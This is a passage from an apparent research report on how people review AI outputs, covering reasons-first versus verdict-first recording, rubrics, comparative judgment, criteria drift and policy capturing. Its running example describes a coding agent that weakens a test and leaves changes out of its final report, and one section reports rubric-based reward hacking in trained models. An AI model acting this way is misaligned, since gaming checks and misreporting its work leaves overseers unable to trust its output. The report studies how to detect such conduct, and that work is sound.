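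In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies to test whether explaining one's thoughts affects performance differently from thinking aloud. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* reports that thinking aloud did not change performance on average, whereas asking people to explain their thoughts improved it. The critics are therefore right that explaining changes judgment. The average improvement fits McDonnell and colleagues' finding that workers judged web pages more accurately when they had to supply an excerpt. Explaining may still harm performance on particular tasks, such as recognising faces.

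A recording of someone thinking aloud shows what they looked at and in what order, and leaves less room for reasons invented afterwards. It is still incomplete, because people can only report thoughts they attend to. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of doctors making diagnoses, points out that cues they process automatically may therefore be missing. A researcher's presence may also encourage people to say what sounds respectable. Reading takes up most of a reviewer's time, and *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* describes the effect of thinking aloud on reading as dependent on many variables. An employer could record a sample of reviews this way and have some reviewers work silently on the same transcripts for comparison.

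### How much of this applies to text

Verbal overshadowing in the strict sense should be a small problem for most reviewers, because most AI outputs are text, not things that are hard to put into words, such as faces, wines or fencing moves. A reviewer can quote the line that changed the expected result from 12 to 11 without losing detail, and can reread the transcript on the screen instead of relying on memory. The problem should be larger for reviewers who judge generated images, voices or video from memory.

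Psychologists disagree about how far to extend the idea. Mega and Volz (2014), in *Thinking about thinking*, treat the face and course experiments as examples of one general error, in which reflection disrupts a sound intuition instead of correcting it. Hatano and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for memory, and warn against extending a theory to other kinds of task without a strong reason. Their caution seems right for evidence a reviewer can quote, such as an altered test. But a reviewer's overall impression of a transcript can depend on things that are harder to quote, such as an agent's sudden change of approach or a final report that sounds too confident. The course experiment shows that people can lose track of what matters even when all the information is in writing.

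Direct evidence from text labelling is limited. In *ER-Test* (2022), agreement between online workers (kappa) was 0.74 when they only labelled texts and 0.70 when they also marked the words that supported the label. The researchers had removed workers who made little effort, which may explain why agreement did not improve as it did for McDonnell and colleagues. The small difference gives no sign that marking words seriously distorted the labels, but a request for reasons could move everyone's verdicts in the same direction without lowering kappa.

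### Storing the verdict before asking for the reason

If explaining a verdict can change it, the employer may get a different verdict depending on whether reviewers explain before or after they decide. Researchers who collect text labels use both orders. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), annotators marked the relevant words in each piece of evidence, then chose a label and explained it. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), they chose a label, then marked the words that supported it. Neither paper tested which order works better.

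The best evidence on writing reasons first comes from law. In Liu (2018), *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Chinese judges read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car and killed one of them. They had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or used excessive force, and what sentence she should receive. Some judges also learned that she was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which should not have affected the sentence. One group decided directly. A second group first wrote down the reasons that might support each of the two verdicts, and a third had to wait at least a minute before deciding. Liu's tables give the average sentences in years:

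| | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Waited first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons removed most of the bias, but so did waiting, which suggests that the judges mainly needed time. Each cell of the table has only 20 to 27 judges. The published abstract describes the reduction from writing as significant, but in these tables it meets only a loose 10% standard, and the reduction from waiting doesn't meet even that. In a separate theft case, writing reasons did not simply make judges ignore the facts. A previous conviction, which they may properly consider, added about a year to the sentence whether or not they wrote reasons first.

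Liu also tested having judges leave the writing of reasons to someone else, as many do with law clerks, and found that this reinforced their biases. That is another argument against having an AI model draft a reviewer's rationale.

These results support recording the verdict first, which preserves the reviewer's hunch before the search for reasons can distort it. They also support having the reviewer write reasons before giving a verdict, since this gives the reviewer a chance to notice a bias or a misreading. An employer can get some of both benefits by asking for a verdict and a probability immediately after the reviewer has read the output, then a reason, then a final verdict and probability. The software should lock the first entry and save any change separately.

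Suppose the reviewer of the coding transcript first enters an 80% chance that the repair is flawed. While writing the reason, the reviewer notices that the edited test had contained a genuine mistake, and lowers the estimate to 30%. If the repair later fails, the first estimate gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the second gets 0.49. After a few hundred cases, the employer could see whether explaining tends to improve or worsen this reviewer's judgment, but only if the file keeps both estimates.

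This order has its own risks. Reviewers who have committed themselves to a verdict may look only for reasons to defend it, and the choice-blindness experiments show how easily people find such reasons. Asking reviewers for the best argument on each side, as Liu did, before they enter the final verdict might counteract this. Employers should also avoid treating changed verdicts as mistakes, or reviewers will stop changing them. A reviewer who expects to be asked for a reason may compose it while reading, in which case the first verdict isn't a pure hunch. Asking for reasons on a random half of the outputs, and only after the reviewer has entered the first verdict, would reduce this problem but leave the other half without reasons.

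No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who review AI outputs judge them better when they record their verdict first or their reasons first. An employer could test this with transcripts that contain planted errors, by randomly assigning each transcript to one of the two orders and comparing the Brier scores of the final verdicts. A third group, in which reviewers wait a minute before giving a verdict and write nothing during that time, would show whether any difference comes from writing the reasons or only from the extra time.

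## Turning judgment into written criteria

Reviewers who explain a verdict in their own words choose what to mention. One may write about a weakened test and another about a misleading report, and nobody can tell whether either looked for the other problem. A rubric, a written list of criteria that reviewers score one at a time, makes their records comparable. But someone first has to write down what makes work good, and even skilled reviewers often can't say what they base their verdicts on.

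### How a rubric is built and scored

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI writes standards for judging AI answers about the news. Senior experts evaluate the same answers in interviews, where they explain which cues they used and what would have changed their minds. A small group then turns recurring patterns into criteria, each with a rating scale and a space for a written reason. The group revises the wording until other experts can apply it consistently. If experts keep disagreeing about a criterion, its definition is often unclear. If they understand it the same way and still disagree about a case, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.

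Experts using the finished standards agreed well on whether an answer was neutral (0.72 on a kappa-like scale). They might also have agreed without the standards, so this figure alone does not show how much the standards contributed.

The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted average, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes. If s_k is 1 when the output meets criterion k and 0 when it doesn't, and w_k is the weight of that criterion, then

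score = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Some rubrics also include negative weights for faults such as invented facts. A simple rubric for coding transcripts might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Transcript 1 | Transcript 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair fixes the bug | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The tests are as strict as before | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The final report covers all changes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent edited only permitted files | 1 | 1 | 1 |
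| The new code is readable | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The totals are equal, but the agent weakened a test in the first transcript and wrote untidy code and an incomplete report in the second. A colleague with the separate scores can see this at once and check the most serious problem by opening the test file. The employer can also change the weights later without having anyone reread the transcripts. Doubling the weight on strict tests would lower the first total to 0.54 and raise the second to 0.77. When two reviewers disagree about a transcript, their separate scores show which criterion they disagree on.

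These benefits depend on the quality of the rubric. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways rubrics fail. For instance, a criterion may be subjective ("the code is elegant"), combine two requirements that need separate scores, or be easy to satisfy without doing good work. Weights can also be wrong. To check the weights, the researchers used the content validity ratio, a measure from educational testing. If n of N experts call a criterion essential, the ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2). With five experts, a criterion that four call essential gets 0.6, and a criterion that only one calls essential gets −0.6.

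They applied this to 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional and technical tasks. Of the 48 rubrics they could score, 10 tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. They also calculated what share of the total score an output could keep if it failed one essential criterion and met all the others. The average of each rubric's worst case was 95%. But the panel was five expert characters played by an AI model, so in some of the 10 cases the human who set the weights may have been right.

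### Structured interviews and delayed verdicts

Employers face a similar choice when they interview job candidates. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer talks to the candidate and reaches one overall conclusion. In a structured interview, every candidate answers questions on the same topics, and the interviewer scores each topic separately. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, MIT Sloan Management Review) reports that most companies still use unstructured interviews, although researchers have long known that hiring judgments are unreliable.

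Research on prediction also supports structure. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work and later reviews of many studies, which found that simple mechanical rules often predict better than clinicians' unstructured judgment. A rule always gives the same answer for the same information, while a person may weigh that information differently from one day to the next. These studies could compare predictions with what happened later, but when the outcome of an AI output stays unknown, an employer may have no way to tell whether a rubric's weights are any good.

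Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony used the lessons from hiring to design the mediating assessments protocol, a procedure for large business decisions such as acquisitions. According to Principus' summary of their article, *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, the decision-makers define in advance which aspects they will assess, assess each one independently on the basis of facts, and only then make the overall evaluation. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, from a later book on inconsistent judgment, recommends the procedure whenever people must weigh several dimensions of a plan or an option.

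The overall evaluation can still draw on intuition. Kahneman said in a Washington Post interview, carried by the NZ Herald, that an essential purpose of the protocol was "to delay intuition". People who form an overall impression early tend to score the separate aspects to match it, which psychologists call the halo effect. The students who reported features that fitted a suggested diagnosis made a similar mistake.

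This is a reason not to record the reviewer's verdict first. An employer who still wants a record of the hunch can use two reviewers. One gives an immediate verdict and probability, and the other, who hasn't seen them, scores the criteria and then gives a verdict. If the first reviewer rejects a transcript that the second scores highly, the rubric may lack a criterion for whatever the first one noticed.

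### An experiment with 51 lawyers

Scoring each criterion separately can also make judgments less accurate. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with comparative judgment, in which a reviewer picks the better of two outputs without scoring either. They recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. The 30 tasks were typical of work at large American law firms, such as listing objections to a subpoena or summarising a credit agreement. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for substance, structure and style and deductions for faults such as invented content.

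Legal documents have no answer key, so the researchers created differences in quality themselves. They instructed an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance. They deliberately kept the differences subtle, and another model, GPT-5.4, rated the excellent answer above the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared each pair. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

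| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual judgments that favoured the better answer | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Tasks on which excellent ranked above good | 53% | 83% |
| Tasks on which good ranked above intermediate | 60% | 93% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Random orderings would give an average rank correlation of zero and a correct choice half the time, so the rubrics did little better than guessing. Comparisons did much better and took less than half as long.

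The two correlations combine everyone's judgments on a task, so they make the difference look larger than it is for any one lawyer. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each independently had a 67% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 93% of the time. Adding more rubric scores doesn't help in this way if the rubric itself is biased toward the wrong answer. For an employer with one reviewer per output, the individual results, 66.9% and 54.2%, are therefore more relevant.

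The criteria rarely distinguished better answers from worse ones. When the researchers compared two answers of different quality, both got the same score on a given criterion about three quarters of the time. Excellent answers got more points than good ones 13.3% of the time and fewer 11.1% of the time. The researchers examined 84 items from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities they had varied, mostly completeness. But many items probably gave the same credit for a passing mention of a point as for a careful analysis of it.

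### How much of the advantage was length

In this experiment, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers did not simply choose the longer answer, or they would have been right almost every time. To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 new judgments. They paired excellent answers the lawyers had judged before with new versions of the weaker answers, made longer than the excellent ones. The lawyers chose the excellent answer in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% with the original weaker answers.

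The researchers assume that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the effect of quality and L the effect of length, then

- before the change, 70.3% = 50% + Q + L
- after it, 43.7% = 50% + Q − L

This gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. About 66% of the original advantage over chance was therefore associated with length, though the share left for everything else could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

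Lawyers may have good reasons to prefer a longer answer, which can cover more exceptions and give fuller reasoning. Rewriting the weaker answers to a target length may also have improved them. Still, the same model implies that lawyers would choose the excellent answer only 57% of the time if both were equally long, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The lawyers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of comparison would remain.

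The speed of the comparisons is another reason for caution. In half of the pairs, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other, and two minutes is rarely enough to read both closely. However, the lawyers saw each answer in two comparisons, so they may have remembered some of the answers.

### Why comparison may have worked better

Yang and colleagues cannot tell which of several explanations is right. Lawyers may recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that nobody had managed to write into a rubric. Reviewers may find it easier to compare two answers than to score one alone, whether or not they have tacit knowledge. Or these particular rubrics may have been poor.

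The results by experience don't fit the first explanation well. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice had the most tacit knowledge, but they picked the intended winner in only 55.7% of comparisons, 5 percentage points more often than with rubrics. Those with four to seven years picked it in 74.3%, 19 points more often than with rubrics. Perhaps the senior lawyers valued something the researchers had not varied, such as brevity. All eight AI models the researchers tested also did better with comparisons, though none has practised law. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the better answer in 89% of comparisons but only 46.5% of the time with rubrics.

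The experiment also can't show which method makes reviewers more consistent. In the 206 cases where more than one lawyer scored the same output with a rubric, agreement was moderate (0.442), but only three comparisons were judged by more than one lawyer.

Comparison seems better for an employer who wants to know which of two models writes better contracts, provided the answers are similar in length. It is less useful for deciding whether to accept one coding transcript, because the preferred transcript of a pair may still contain a weakened test. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a compromise in which reviewers read the criteria as a reminder and then make an overall comparison.

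### Asking a thousand people for criteria

Rubrics can also help explain preferences on questions without a correct answer. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw up to 20 questions to a chatbot on which people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each question, they ranked four possible answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). They could also add and rate their own criteria.

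Many people struggled to write criteria. The team used language models to remove items that ignored the instructions, such as "I like this", as well as vague, irrelevant and contradictory ones. One person asked for an answer to "be neutral and take a position on one side". Around 15,000 items on 986 questions remained. Some of the rejected items were probably careless, but others may have come from people who had a preference they couldn't put into words. A ranking can record such a preference, but the rubric loses it when the item is removed.

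The full version of the dataset keeps all usable items, including conflicting ones. On the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. Each item that an answer meets adds to the answer's score the item's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The team then divides the sum by the highest achievable total. An item that 16 people rate at +6 on average adds 6 × 2 = 12. Participants never saw the items that others had written, so an item that its author rates at +10 adds 10 × 1 = 10. One person's strong opinion can therefore count for almost as much as a milder view held by 16 people.

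For the core version, language models, with some human review, merged similar criteria for each question and kept up to four highly rated ones that did not conflict. An answer's score is the share of these criteria that it meets. Scoring this way is simpler than with the full version but favours the majority's views, so the full version is needed to see whose views a score leaves out.

To test the scores, 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, ranked new answers to 140 of the questions. Each person ranked three answers: the crowd's earlier favourite, a rewrite that followed the rubric, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed better with the crowd's average ranking, matching its order for 75% of pairs with the full version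 and 76% with the core version. In both tests, guessing would be right half the time.

These results show that the criteria capture part of what people want, but they aren't strong enough to justify replacing an individual's choice with the rubric's scores. The scores were also more reliable when they were far apart. If two answers have almost the same score, the rubric is little help in predicting which one people will prefer.

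The criteria are more useful for finding out why one model scores higher than another. For example, when a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one version of GPT-5 met all four core criteria. Another met only two, because it did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love or provide a short script. Someone who thinks a chatbot should not push parents to express unconditional love can delete that criterion and see whether the models' ranking changes, which they could not do with only a record of which answer people preferred.

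### Criteria drift

The methods described so far mostly assume that people know their criteria before they start scoring. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often work out their criteria as they score. They watched nine professionals who build software with language models use a tool called EvalGen. It suggests criteria, has the user grade some outputs as good or bad, and looks for automatic checks that match those grades. Most participants worked on a prompt that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

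As they graded, some participants added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. Another participant saw "#Nike" in some outputs and "Nike" in others, and had to decide whether the hashtag mattered. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

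People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to start grading to discover what their criteria are. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. It makes old records hard to interpret, because "good" can mean different things at the start and end of a session. Reviewers who try to stay consistent can hide the change. One participant gave outputs a bad grade to match earlier grades, despite no longer thinking the outputs were bad.

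*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats drift as a normal part of learning what matters and presents a scoring tool designed around it. Suppose the reviewer of coding transcripts starts with the criterion "all tests pass", then finds a transcript in which the agent changed a test, and adds "the tests are as strict as before". The addition improves the criteria, and few people would have thought of it without seeing such a case.

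But reviewers can fit their criteria too closely to the examples they see. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs to write criteria for AI advice. Each person first wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised or added to them after reading three AI answers. Five language models did the same.

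The experts contributed much of their specialist knowledge before they saw any answers. For breakfast cereals, one dietitian set a limit on added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre and protein. After reading the answers, all the groups wrote criteria about features in them. The human participants also wrote some in response to errors or gaps, but the language models did not. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone could produce criteria that fit flawed answers. For example, if all three answers leave out the amount of protein, criteria that a model bases on them may omit it too.

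Drift can also lower standards. The participants who stopped requiring every name to be a proper noun may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Neither study can show which, because neither compared the old and new criteria with an independent measure of quality.

An employer could use planted errors to test whether revised criteria are better than the old ones. Reviewers would revise their criteria while reading one set of transcripts, and then other reviewers would score a fresh set with either the old or the new version. If the new version finds more of the planted errors without rejecting more sound work, the reviewers have learned something. If it works better only on the first set, they have fitted it to those examples. The employer would need to keep a dated copy of every version and record which one the reviewer used for each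 score.

Freezing the criteria does not solve the problem either. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an AI judge that never changes can come to agree less with people because the cases it receives change. For example, a rubric written for agents that fix bugs may have no criterion for an agent that deletes a customer's data.

### When models learn to satisfy the rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train models. An AI judge checks each answer against every criterion, and the model learns to produce answers with high total scores. Wherever the written criteria differ from what the experts wanted, the model can gain points without improving the answer.

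In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medical advice using rubrics that added up points. Its score on criteria of the kind used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by doctors and kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When someone wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to get medical help should not be buried in a long text.

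The problem arises partly because the points for each criterion are added together, so a model can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as it moved when they only paraphrased an answer.

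The researchers then grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. In the coding rubric above, an employer could group "the repair fixes the bug" with "the tests are as strict as before". The transcript with the weakened test would lose all 6 points for the group, dropping its score from 0.7 to 0.4, while the other transcript would keep its 0.7. In the medical experiment, grouping the criteria and adding conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, which was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

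Checking each criterion more carefully helps, but it doesn't catch problems that the criteria leave out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model won when strong AI judges used the rubric but lost when similar judges compared the answers without it. The rubric did not cover precision, relevance or concision, so the model could meet the criteria while its answers got worse in those ways.

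The damage depends on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges that saw no rubric both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but almost always preferred the trained model's creative and other writing. AI models rather than doctors also applied the doctors' criteria, so it is uncertain how much the quality of the medical answers declined.

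## Inferring a reviewer's criteria from choices and behaviour

A rubric can only contain criteria that someone has put into words. An employer can avoid this limit by letting reviewers judge as usual and inferring afterwards what drove their verdicts. The reviewer of the coding transcript would still record only "reject", but after a hundred verdicts an analyst could estimate how much this reviewer minds an edited test, an incomplete report or untidy code. This takes no extra time from the reviewer and avoids the risk that having to explain a verdict will distort it. However, the inferred criteria may fit the verdicts well without being the ones the reviewer used.

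### Policy capturing

Policy capturing fits a statistical model to a person's decisions to estimate which cues drive those decisions. As early as 1923, Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, suggested using linear models to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind", according to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979).

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes the usual procedure. The analyst lists the cues and scores each case on every cue. For a coding agent's transcript, the cues might be the number of tests the agent edited, the length of the repair and the share of changes that the final report mentions. The reviewer then rates each transcript, for example from 0 (sound) to 100 (badly flawed). Linear regression finds the weighted sum of the cues that best fits the ratings, and the weights are the reviewer's captured "policy". If the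 reviewer only accepts or rejects, the analyst uses logistic regression instead.

The method needs many verdicts from the same person. Dawes puts the minimum at 15 to 20 cases per cue, because with fewer, fitted weights predict new cases no better than equal weights. A model with five cues would therefore need 75 to 100 transcripts.

### The lens model equation

A captured policy describes the reviewer but doesn't show whether the reviewer is right. To find that out, the analyst needs to know the truth about each case, such as how many hidden tests each repair fails, and fits a second weighted sum of the same cues to it. The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens through which people see a truth they can't observe directly, so researchers call this pair of models the lens model. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects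 them:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

All five quantities are correlations, for which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

- r is the reviewer's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the truth.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
- Rs is the correlation between the reviewer's ratings and the weighted sum that best predicts them. Researchers usually read it as consistency, because someone who applied the same weights every time would score 1.
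- G is the match between the two weighted sums. It is high if the reviewer gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of errors, meaning the part of the ratings and the part of the truth that the weighted sums fail to predict.

Suppose G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0. The reviewer's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50. If the employer replaces the reviewer with the captured policy, a formula that applies the same weights every time, Rs becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The analyst built the formula from the reviewer's ratings, without using the truth. It is more accurate than the reviewer because it leaves out the variation caused by tiredness, boredom and distraction.

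If C is 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.71 × 0.60 = 0.13, and the reviewer also reaches 0.63. If C is higher, replacing the reviewer with the model would lower accuracy.

C measures valid judgment that a weighted sum of the listed cues misses. Suppose the reviewer rates some repairs lower than the cues predict because the test run finished too fast, which nobody had listed as a cue. If those repairs also fail more hidden tests than the cues predict, the errors in predicting ratings and test results are correlated, and C is positive. Random lapses of attention would not produce this correlation. C can also be positive because the reviewer combines listed cues in a way that a weighted sum can't represent, such as lowering the rating for an edited test only when the report doesn't disclose the edit.

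An employer who never learns the truth can calculate the weights and Rs but not C. A low Rs could then mean either that the reviewer is erratic or that they are relying on good cues the analyst didn't list.

### Models that outperform the people they copy

Goldberg tested whether models of judges' ratings were more accurate than the judges themselves. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used the results of a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a model to each psychologist's ratings using the questionnaire's 11 scores, then compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. The model was more accurate than the psychologist in 86% of these comparisons. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 79% of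 comparisons.

But the improvement was small, from an average accuracy of 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for their models. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient gave 0.35, and a model of that average was slightly less accurate. Like modelling, averaging removes random variation, but it also cancels some of the quirks that a model of one person would copy. An employer who can afford several reviews per transcript may gain more from averaging them than from modelling each reviewer.

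Dawes (1971) found the same pattern in admissions to the University of Oregon's graduate psychology programme, where a model of the admissions committee was more accurate than the committee. The committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave the students, although this figure comes from 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted.

Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 78 papers covering 259 sets of judgments, on subjects from the weather to job candidates. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249. The average accuracy was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of their judgments. The average C was only 0.05, which suggests that people rarely know much beyond the listed cues.

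That average probably understates what experienced reviewers know. Many of the experiments did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those. In most of the experiments, researchers also gave people a few ready-made numbers, which left little else to notice. C averaged 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves, as someone reading a transcript does, and 0.17 among experts.

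Putting the averages for each group into the equation gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

| | G | Re | Rs | C | Person | Model of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The last two columns are only approximate, because multiplying averages isn't the same as averaging products. The experts had different and less predictable tasks, so their lower accuracy doesn't mean they were worse at the same work. But the model's advantage almost disappears for experts, so an employer has much less reason to replace an expert with a formula than to replace a novice.

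*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* warns that earlier summaries may have led to wrong conclusions about when models help, because they did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error. The results also depend on how the analyst prepares the cues. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of them predicted more accurately than the models of their own judgments. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, which had very uneven distributions, 72% of the models predicted more accurately than the officers.

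Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people's judgment improves when they are shown their own captured weights or told the outcome of each case. People learned more when researchers told them how the cues were related to the truth. Most of the tasks were artificial laboratory tasks, but the finding suggests that an employer who sends outcomes back to reviewers should also point out which features the failed repairs had in common.

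### The weights people say they use

Analysts can also ask people how much each cue matters to them and compare the answers with the fitted weights. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early comparisons in 1971 and found that people tend to overstate the importance of minor cues. People believe they weigh many cues, but two or three usually account for most of their judgments. A 1972 study of stockbrokers found that those with longer careers described their own weights less accurately.

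People may know more about how they weigh criteria than they can express as numbers. In later experiments by Reilly and Doherty, many students could pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's. An employer could similarly show a reviewer several sets of fitted weights and ask which one they recognize as their own.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret. Goldberg's psychologists believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores, yet simple weighted sums of the scores did at least as well as they did. The psychologists may have been wrong about their own thinking, but a weighted sum can also imitate more complicated reasoning. Goldberg describes an experiment in which the correct answers followed a rule that a weighted sum can't fully express. One participant learned to judge the cases with an accuracy of 0.84, and a weighted sum fitted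 to this person's answers reached 0.89.

### Principles recovered from preference pairs

Classical policy capturing works only if someone can list the cues and turn them into numbers. Language models can now propose the cues and write the result in ordinary sentences.

Inverse Constitutional AI (Arduin Findeis and colleagues, 2025) is a method that starts from pairs of responses and people's choices between them. A language model reads each pair and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "prefer the more concise answer". Software groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the principles that agree with the most choices form a short list called a constitution. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) describes the final test as reconstruction, in which a model that has only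 the constitution tries to reproduce the original choices.

A reconstruction can't match every recorded choice, because people are inconsistent. Suppose a rater picks the answer they favour 80% of the time and the other one by mistake the rest of the time. Judging the same pair twice, the rater would make the same choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, which was also the rate among the ten people who judged the same pairs again after three days. Even a flawless account of this rater's preferences would match only 80% of the recorded choices. A constitution that matches 75% may therefore be nearly complete, but the employer can't know this without repeated judgments. Two quite different constitutions may also match the choices equally well.

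Another method finds the cues with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks down a language model's internal representation of a text into features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something people can name, such as a joke or a refusal. The analyst calculates how the two responses in each pair differ on these features, then uses regression to find which differences predict the choice. In 2025, Rajiv Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven collections of human preferences. They found that a small number of features accounted for most of what could be predicted, and that preferences differed between groups of raters. Reddit users, for example, liked jokes and informality, which the annotators of two other collections disliked. The method can reveal a cue that nobody thought to list, but someone still has to decide what each feature means.

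Developers already use models of reviewers on a large scale. In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's choices to score new answers, and these scores guide the chatbot's training. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) captured the policy of such a reward model.

Researchers had GPT-4 label each conversation in a public preference dataset for 19 features, then regressed a reward model's scores on those labels. With the other features held equal, harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones. Before it was trained on these preferences, the model had scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones.

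The trained reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of the pairs. In the lens model's terms, it may have filtered out the raters' careless mistakes, or it may have failed to capture something valid that they had noticed. Revel and colleagues found some support for the first explanation. In pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice both before and after training, GPT-4's choice matched the human one only 34% of the time. But two AI models can miss the same things, so their agreement doesn't prove that the people were wrong.

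### From comments in the margin to a rubric

Yoshida and colleagues start from comments that reviewers attach to particular passages, so their method falls between asking for criteria and inferring them. A language model reads a collection of such comments and drafts a rubric. Each criterion states when to comment, what concern to raise and how to avoid confusing it with similar criteria, and it includes examples. The model then uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer wrote about each passage. An AI judge scores every prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it captures the real comment, and the model revises the criteria that led to poor predictions. After ten rounds, the researchers chose the best version and tested it on new documents:

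| Task | No rubric | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tasks | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |
| Cybersecurity (synthetic comments) | 1.18 | 7.13 | 7.43 |
| Essays (real comments) | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Research proposals (real comments) | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |

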